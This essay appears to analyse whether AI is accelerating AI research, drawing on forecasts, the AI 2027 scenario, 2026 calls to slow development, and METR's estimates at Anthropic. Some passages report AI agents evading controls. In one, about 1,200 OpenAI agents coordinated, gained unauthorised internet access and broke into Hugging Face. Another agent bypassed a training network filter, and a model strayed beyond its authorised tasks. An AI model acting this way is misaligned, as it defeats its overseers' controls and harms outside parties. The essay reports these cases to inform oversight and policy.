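Customer spending is the strongest evidence against slow adoption. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). The Business Times reported that it exceeded $40 billion by August 2026, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in September. Reuters, citing a single source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion.

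Together the two companies took in roughly 0.1% of world output. That is about where the AI part started in the example of a two-part economy, where the outcome depended on whether that part tripled each year or grew tenfold. OpenAI's revenue has grown at close to the slower rate. If the two companies' combined revenue kept tripling each year, it would reach about 1% of world output after two years and 8% after four. Few industries have sustained such growth at that size, and revenue measures only what customers spend, some of it on trials they may abandon. But companies would be unlikely to spend this much on a technology they could not yet use at all.

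### Workers who need no new factory

People who expect a fast transition reply that electrification is a poor guide to AI that can replace a whole employee. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called such a system a "drop-in remote worker" in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Firms already employ people they never meet, giving them an email address, access to files and a manager, and expecting useful work within weeks. An AI that could use the same arrangements would need no special software and little redesign.

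The electric motor at Taftville was also a drop-in replacement, for a steam engine, but it changed little because nobody redesigned the mill. However, power was a small part of a factory's costs, while labour is the largest cost in most economies. A firm that replaced half its office staff with AI at a tenth of their wages would save a great deal even if it kept every procedure the same. Redesign would bring further gains, but the first ones would not depend on it.

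The argument depends on an AI that can replace the employee. A human remote worker who makes a costly mistake once a month may still be worth employing, because the worker remembers it, answers for it and asks for help when unsure. A client may want a named person to hold responsible, and the law may require a licensed one. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore treat the AI remote worker as a product that companies have yet to finish. New firms may avoid some of these obstacles by building their work around AI from the start, as new factories did with electricity, but they still need time to take customers from established firms.

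AI companies face few of these obstacles when they automate their own research. They build the tools, understand their faults, can check much of the output by running it, and don't need a customer's permission. AI came to write most of Anthropic's code within a year and a half, while use among American firms rose by only four percentage points in eight months. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore weak evidence about the speed of AI research. Research could change completely while most firms carry on as before, until the results are useful enough for customers to want them or dangerous enough to affect people who never adopted them.

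### Results that should change minds

Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view, because it concerns AI's effects and not its abilities. They also decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, saying that political choices will shape it. Both positions are consistent, but they make the view hard to refute. They plan to turn their testing project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into a warning system that identifies when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. People can then measure how long the field takes to change after AI crosses that threshold.

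If the use of AI rose from a few percent of working hours to half of them in five years, it would be spreading several times faster than electricity spread through factories, and the forecast of a transition lasting decades would be wrong. That forecast would also be wrong if AI companies' revenue kept tripling until it made up a large part of the economy, or if hospitals and other heavily regulated employers reorganised as quickly as software firms.

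Those who expect a fast transition should become less confident if AI could reliably complete projects lasting weeks, at a fraction of a worker's wage, and several years later firms had neither more output nor fewer staff. The gap between code written and software released is an early test. It should narrow if firms only need time to adapt, and persist if the limit is deciding what to build. Someone who expects an explosion only inside the laboratories could accept all of this, but should become less confident if AI wrote the code and ran the experiments at an AI company for years and the models improved no faster than when people did the work.

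## Dated scenarios since 2024, forecasts, and calls to slow down

Growth models can describe the conditions for an intelligence explosion, but they don't predict when one would happen. Since 2024, several forecasters have attached particular years to the argument, so readers can compare their predictions with what happened. As those years have come closer, employees and heads of AI companies have begun to ask whether the industry should slow down.

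### A decade of progress in one year

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. A leading company could then run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers, and he expected them to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He estimated that algorithms had been getting about 3.2 times as efficient every year, so a decade of progress would make them 100,000 times as efficient.

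This requires only a tenfold speed-up from a workforce thousands of times larger, which allows for a lot of duplicated work and diminishing returns. Aschenbrenner accepted that chips for experiments would be scarce, but thought automated researchers would plan better experiments and make fewer mistakes. Whether that is enough depends on how easily labour can replace compute, and the evidence on this is inconclusive.

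### *AI 2027*, stage by stage

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others, follows a fictional American company month by month. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, had published a similar scenario in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that earlier scenario could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years.

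The table gives the stages of the new scenario. The speed-up is how many times faster algorithms improve than they would with human researchers alone.

| Stage | Date | Speed-up | Time to the next stage for people alone | Time in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: programs better than the best human coder, faster and cheaply | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years | 5 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for all AI research | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years | 3 months |
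| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years | 1 month |
| Superintelligence: much better than the best people at every mental task | December 2027 | 2,000 | – | – |

For each stage, the forecasters estimated how long people would need to reach the next one, then adjusted for the speed-up. A stage that needs four years of human research would take almost ten months at five times the human pace and about two months at 25 times. The speed-up rises from 5 to 25 during that stage, so the scenario allows five months for it. In total, the scenario fits 118 years of human research into nine months.

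The long periods for human research are guesses, since nobody has gone from an excellent AI researcher to a vastly superhuman one. The forecast depends just as much on the speed-ups. If all of them were a fifth as large, the nine months would become almost four years.

*ai 2027*, a collection of passages from Astral Codex Ten, answers the objection that a shortage of compute would stop the acceleration. It argues that about half of AI progress since 2020 came from better algorithms, so if algorithms improved ten times as fast and compute did not grow at all, overall progress would still be five times as fast. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on researchers being able to improve algorithms ten times as fast without more chips, which is the point in dispute.

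AI 2027 is so detailed that it is bound to be wrong in places. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the co-authors, recalls giving the goals that the AI systems develop in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He and his co-authors have also said that the scenario was faster than their median forecasts when they published it.

### How the scenario has held up

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded to write the scenario, reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. A later assessment put the pace at about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated it at 70% to 90%.

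If all the scenario's dates after April 2025 slipped in proportion, progress at 70% to 90% of its pace would bring superintelligence between spring 2028 and early 2029. At 65%, the lowest grade, the superhuman coder would arrive in March 2028 and superintelligence in May 2029, only a year and a half later than in the scenario.

But the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. Uplift, the gain in speed from using AI, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Because uplift drives the explosion in the scenario, the average overstated the scenario's accuracy on the point that matters most. AI companies' revenue was 80% of the prediction and later overtook it.

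By August, Lifland and his co-authors were using uplift to forecast an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their simplest model assumes that the gain in coding speed (the speed-up minus 1) keeps doubling at a constant rate. Kokotajlo put the threshold at a speed-up of 20, or a gain of 19. Reaching that threshold from a gain of 1 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months if each takes five months. The table shows how much the date depends on today's speed-up.

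| Coding speed-up in 2026 | Time for the gain to double | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (survey of Anthropic's staff) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 2 times (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 times (top of the range in a METR study) | 5 months | May 2029 |

The survey figure is probably too high, while METR thought its own figures were too low because people who found AI most useful were less likely to take part. The forecasters combined this model with others and with their own judgement, and their medians still differed. Kokotajlo's was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would take until after 2070. Their full model now includes the time needed to train each new system, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely, as Ord's argument about rounds implies.

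These dates were revised in less than three months. In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, a level reached five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of this below 4%. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

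Most of Lifland and colleagues' simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate, the median date is February 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods depend on the METR report or on Anthropic's own surveys and ratings. According to The Indian Express, METR said that Anthropic had removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues also warned that they wrote the analysis quickly and that it might contain errors.

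The measure that was furthest behind the scenario in February was therefore ahead of it nine months later. AI's contribution may have grown very fast in 2026, or at least one of the measurements may be badly wrong. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, suspects the measurements. He cites OpenAI's figures for the length of task its AI can complete 80% of the time in real internal work. Between June and October, this length grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's tests would predict. He argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in ordinary research because they favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade. His data are a better test of daily usefulness than a benchmark, but they come mainly from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, had not published comparable figures.

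### Forecasts two decades apart

Larger groups of forecasters give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. It published their answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make predictions, fall in between. The table uses the Metaculus figures from July 2026.

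| Forecasters | What has to exist | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that a company would prefer to all its human AI researchers | 2027 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI that passes several tests, including a school exam and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | General AI that also passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
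| Experts | The same | 2050 |

Part of the gap arises because the forecasts are about different events. An AI could replace AI researchers without being good at law or nursing administration, and adding a physical task makes Metaculus's date four years later. The forecasts also rest on different assumptions. Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown, while the panel's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts gave that a median chance of 80%, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%.

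Different definitions explain only part of the gap. Lifland and colleagues also forecast AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which would easily meet the institute's standard. They give it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, about two decades before the panel's median. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether automated AI research would quickly produce AI that is good at everything else.

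The panel answered in April and May 2026, before that summer's most capable models were released. The institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. But even if that expert's date for AGI is ten years too late, the corrected date would be around 2040, so the error gives little support to a forecast of 2027.

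### A warning from laboratories and universities

In September 2026, an unusually prominent group supported the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and an Anthropic co-founder. They mention extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. If METR's time horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it will reach about 1,700 hours by June 2028, or ten months of full-time work. If it doubles every seven months, as it did until 2024, it will reach only about six weeks of full-time work.

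They also estimate how many AI researchers a company could run. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that take a person a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's models. The figure also doesn't measure how many of those researchers could do useful work at once.

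They worry most that such a workforce would escape human oversight. As people do less of the research, they may lose both the chance to notice faults and the skill to correct them, and a model with harmful aims could pass them on to its successor. They cite an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests. The agents set up a message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is evidence that AI agents can already work together to evade controls, but not that they could stay out of their developer's control for long.

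Chan and colleagues leave much open. The evidence on compute is mixed, they have no direct evidence on delays such as training time, and nobody has measured which research tasks will resist automation. AI might also become superhuman in mathematics and hacking long before it does in other fields, which would give society more time. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that they regard an explosion as far from certain. They argue for acting now because the harm could be large and there would be little time to act once an explosion began.

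They set three priorities for governments:

1. Find out what is happening. Companies would have to report the kind of figures that Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish. Outside auditors might work inside the companies, as inspectors do at American nuclear plants.
2. Prepare ways to slow or direct the process. A government could limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, keep automated research on isolated networks, and arrange with data centres to pause particular projects. Countries would also need ways to check that others were keeping an agreement.
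3. Prepare society, with emergency plans, medical defences against engineered diseases, and safeguards that keep officials from using AI to escape legal limits.

Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse the powers in the second item, using badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favours.

### Pauses, proposals and opponents in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

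On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer and that companies had to slow down so that work on preventing harm could keep up. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and the industry set the pace together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call.

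Safety failures had already halted some work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, the company paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI announced a wider pause in late September, which the Press Trust of India attributed to an agent that had bypassed a network filter during training. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer.

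Opponents of a general slowdown have different reasons. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump had promised never to "stifle" AI, and Axios quoted him as writing that the only guardrail it needs is a strong and smart president. ETV Bharat reports that his administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. On 29 September, six of them signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Such a delay protects customers, but it does not slow research if the company keeps using the unreleased model to build the next one. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that much of the industry depends on, also disagreed with Amodei. A slowdown could reduce Nvidia's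 sales, though that does not show that he is wrong.

In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested a common measure for speed limits. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), companies would agree not to push a model's "perplexity", a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, below a set level until they could monitor the model well enough. OpenAI's figures fall from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models. Perplexity in the usual sense is never below 1, so these figures are presumably on another scale. Training a model to reason can also make it more capable without changing this score, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss the kind of training that probably caused much of the speed-up since 2024.

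On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The most specific would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement by requiring a company with a much more capable new model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

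A waiting period sets a minimum length for each round of improvement. If a model takes 90 days to train and is the main tool for building its successor, a 14-day wait makes each round 16% longer, and a 90-day wait makes it twice as long. In the growth model, a three-month delay in using new discoveries greatly slowed progress but did not stop it from accelerating. Amodei therefore also wants regulators to block models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, but he has not proposed any levels.

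### Why one company cannot easily slow down alone

A company that stops alone bears all the disadvantages of stopping but removes only part of the danger, because its competitors can keep building equally risky systems. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

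Faster research makes the problem worse. A company that pauses for three months now loses three months of progress at the current pace. If rivals' automated research were ten times as fast, they would gain two and a half years' worth in the same three months. The pressure to continue would be strongest when a pause could do the most good, which is a reason to agree on rules beforehand. Short pauses would also slow progress only slightly. A company that in one year makes what used to be two years of progress would still make about 1.8 years' worth if it stopped for six weeks. Anthropic's delay was only partial, because it continued smaller-scale research.

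Amodei considers a complete halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. A US slowdown would therefore slow China too, and the United States could probably keep some of its lead without a treaty.

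Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making superintelligence safe will probably take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. American law might be enough if safety research needs only a few more months, but not if it needs ten years, since even ChinaTalk's estimate puts the American lead at 14 months.

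Any agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training it postponed, and that the company decides for itself what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. The evaluators Amodei proposes would have the same access as employees and could check both. A rival that admitted no evaluators could keep using its newest model to build the next one, and its competitors might not find out until it released that model.

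## How much AI has sped up AI research, measured from 2025 to November 2026

The urgency of a speed limit on AI research depends on how much AI already speeds up that research. For a long time, researchers outside AI companies could only measure narrower effects, such as how long a programmer takes to fix a bug with and without AI.

### Programmers who were slower with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

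This result is out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness. It covers early-2025 tools, used by people who knew their projects better than any model did and had to check or rewrite much of the code the AI produced. Their errors in estimating how much AI helped them still matter, because much of the later evidence from AI companies is staff estimates of their own gains.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more programmers, and reported data from it in February 2026 (METR 2026). Programmers who returned from the first trial finished tasks in about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in about 4% less, though the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. By then many programmers did not want to work without AI, even when METR paid them. Some declined to take part, and others did not submit the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the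 trial probably missed the largest gains.

A survey avoids this difficulty but again relies on people's own estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, mostly engineers, researchers and academics, how much more value they created with AI. The gain in value can be smaller than the gain in speed. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken days by hand, but might never have built it without AI. The gains of 1.4 to 2 times that Cunningham and colleagues took from this survey are therefore gains in value. Given the results of the first trial, even these seem more likely to be too high than too low.

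### What the laboratories count

The companies' own figures are larger. At Anthropic, where AI now writes most of the code, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. An engineer who used to spend a third of the week writing code and now spends none can do at most 1.5 times as much work.

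Anthropic's automation index comes closer to measuring research. According to the company's September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Claude "led" under 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If the 26% is right, this work now takes people no time, and they spend the time saved on the other 74%, then the company does about 1.35 times as much research (1/0.74). The gain would be smaller if supervising Claude takes a lot of time, or if Claude leads many projects that nobody would have bothered with before, so the index can rise steeply while the pace of progress hardly changes.

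OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. The announcement describes what an AI can do when someone gives it a suitable task, and contains no estimate of how much sooner the next model will arrive. OpenAI's next target is an automated researcher by March 2028.

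Tests and surveys inside the companies have also proved hard to interpret. In its August risk report, Anthropic scored its models on how well they could substitute for its researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased "Model 2". Mythos 5 scored lower than its predecessor, so either the test is noisy or it measures something that does not rise steadily with general ability. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the report's staff survey offered little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

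### Research that the original authors rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents directly by giving them research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asking the researchers who wrote those papers to judge the results. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

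Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and authors may judge another approach to their own question harshly. But the agents failed where Lambert expected them to, in judging what was worth doing rather than in writing the code. Such agents could still be very useful to human researchers by doing all the engineering while the humans decide what is worth doing.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, from September, Naam calculated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an explosion. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger based on the estimates of Anthropic's staff, but roughly 3 to 7 times stronger based on the gains from METR's survey, which overlaps with Naam's range. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whose estimates of AI's usefulness to believe.

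### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published an estimate that does not depend on anyone's opinion of their own productivity. From 12 August to 29 October, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff had worked with Anthropic's internal data. The data included test scores of unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, computing power by type of training, headcount and spending on AI agents, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

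The main public result uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A reader's redrawn graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) shows a recent trend of 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

The estimate depends partly on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express describes three of them, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there was a single step up at Mythos and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

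METR's overall judgement is a little less precise than the statistical result: it puts the pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that other ways of doing the calculation gave anything from 1.1, which would be almost no acceleration, to 2.9. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that almost every version gave a figure near two, though members of the team still disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

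A doubling surprised many people in the field, including some at METR. Research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, so a company would need much more of some other input to speed up substantially. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from AI, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year and now says he was seriously wrong. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also looked for limits in algorithms, data, and the compute for training and experiments, and found none likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of these limits changed several times as more data arrived.

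Outsiders can check very little of this, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the roughly 100-page report METR had submitted. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish defended the removal on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, but he accepted that it makes METR's work harder to check. METR says the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

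Ord raised the best objection to the visible evidence. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he finds progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. About 21 of last year's 29 points would then come from the new pace and the other 8 from the jump. The redrawn graph is also consistent with a jump at Mythos, with a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR's finding about compute does not fully answer Ord's objection, because compute can grow at a steady average rate and still arrive in large steps.

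The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were never METR's main reason, just the part that Anthropic left in. METR adds that the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a reason to give the estimate some weight, since METR had no obvious motive to exaggerate and had not expected the result. But others cannot check the hidden evidence for errors. A partial check comes from Tadepalli, who tested the finding against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

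Even a correct figure might not describe AI progress in general. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, which is Naam's complaint about benchmarks. Companies may also train their models too closely to the tests. Anthropic's speed-up is smaller when measured against its competitors' progress than against its own past, perhaps because it was catching up after a slow start. The index can also understate progress. Improvement in AI's mathematics scores has hardly sped up, yet AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were rising quickly and getting harder to measure.

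### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR had no decisive evidence for its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher told METR that promising directions had emerged only because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Most of the help is like this, with people directing the work and Claude assisting. METR found early signs of AI working more independently, but no case in which it had carried out a major, high-impact piece of model training by itself.

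The scores began to climb faster just as Claude became able to write code alone for hours. This timing also suggests that AI caused the speedup, but only weakly, because METR itself thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, and Anthropic attributed the gains of Mythos Preview to human research.

If the causes add up, AI contributed 80% of the 0.9 increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, or 0.72. AI alone would then have raised the pace to 1.72, and other causes added the remaining 0.18. If the causes multiply instead, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.9^0.8, or 1.67. The table repeats the first calculation for other estimates of the total, and for a case in which AI accounts for only half the increase.

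| Total pace (old pace = 1) | With AI's part only, at 80% | With AI's part only, at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low case) | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 (Ord) | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 (AECI) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3.0 (METR's high case) | 2.60 | 2.00 |

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. Those who used the best internal model in October estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

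Greenblatt takes software progress to be proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the chips used for research and experiments. If labour increases and compute stays fixed, progress therefore speeds up by a smaller factor than the increase in labour.

| Gain in research labour | Pace of progress if research compute stays the same |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times (low end of METR's survey) | 1.2 |
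| 2 times (high end of METR's survey) | 1.5 |
| 4 times (Anthropic's earlier staff survey) | 2.1 |
| 12 times (Anthropic's October polls) | 3.9 |

A 12-fold gain in labour productivity would have nearly quadrupled the pace, which is above METR's high case. Under the formula, a 1.72-fold speed-up requires labour to become about 2.7 times as productive, well below the gain the staff reported but above the one found in the wider survey.

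The same formula also casts doubt on the 80% figure. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that when a company's researchers suddenly test more ideas, the company has a strong reason to give them more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from research compute. After allowing for extra research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

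Suppose AI made research labour 1.9 times as productive and Anthropic expanded research compute by the same factor, making progress 1.9 times as fast. The labour gain alone would have made progress 1.42 times as fast, which would credit AI with 47% of the speed-up. The extra compute alone would have made it 1.33 times as fast, which would leave 63% for AI. Both figures are defensible because each input makes the other more useful, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made them worth buying, AI was also indirectly responsible for the compute's contribution. The distinction still matters for policy because, if Tadepalli is right, a government could remove much of the speed-up by limiting research compute, without restricting how researchers use AI.

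### The line that Anthropic had drawn

Anthropic had committed in advance to a threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it planned to protect its models much better against theft and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development.

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private figures, and said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of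 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Measurements of this kind cannot distinguish a speed-up of 1.97 from one of 2. With an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, the company could be well below a threshold of 2 or far above it. Unless the rule specifies how to treat this uncertainty, an exact threshold leaves the company to decide whether it has crossed it.

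Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents it publishes with its models, gave lower figures in the autumn than METR's 1.9. The card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer, unreleased models. Each of the three figures covers a different set of models, so together they don't show that the speed-up grew from 1.5 to 1.9 in a few weeks.

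McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its progress "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, the company has since said in a filing for its sale of shares that it has crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models, and that it is still evaluating the implications.

OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, on a scale based mainly on what a model can do. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, defines "High" as a gain, compared with 2024, equal to giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". If such an assistant doubles a researcher's output, Greenblatt's formula gives progress about 1.5 times as fast with the same research compute, so OpenAI could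 reach "High" with a modest speed-up. The next level, "Critical", requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The second route requires a fivefold speed-up, which is two and a half times METR's estimate for Anthropic.

### What a doubled rate leaves open

Even if METR is right about both the doubling and AI's part in it, that would not show self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic also added staff and chips. By the additive calculation, AI contributes 0.72 of a total pace of 1.9, or 38%. The rest comes from everything else that contributes to the company's progress, including the added staff and chips.

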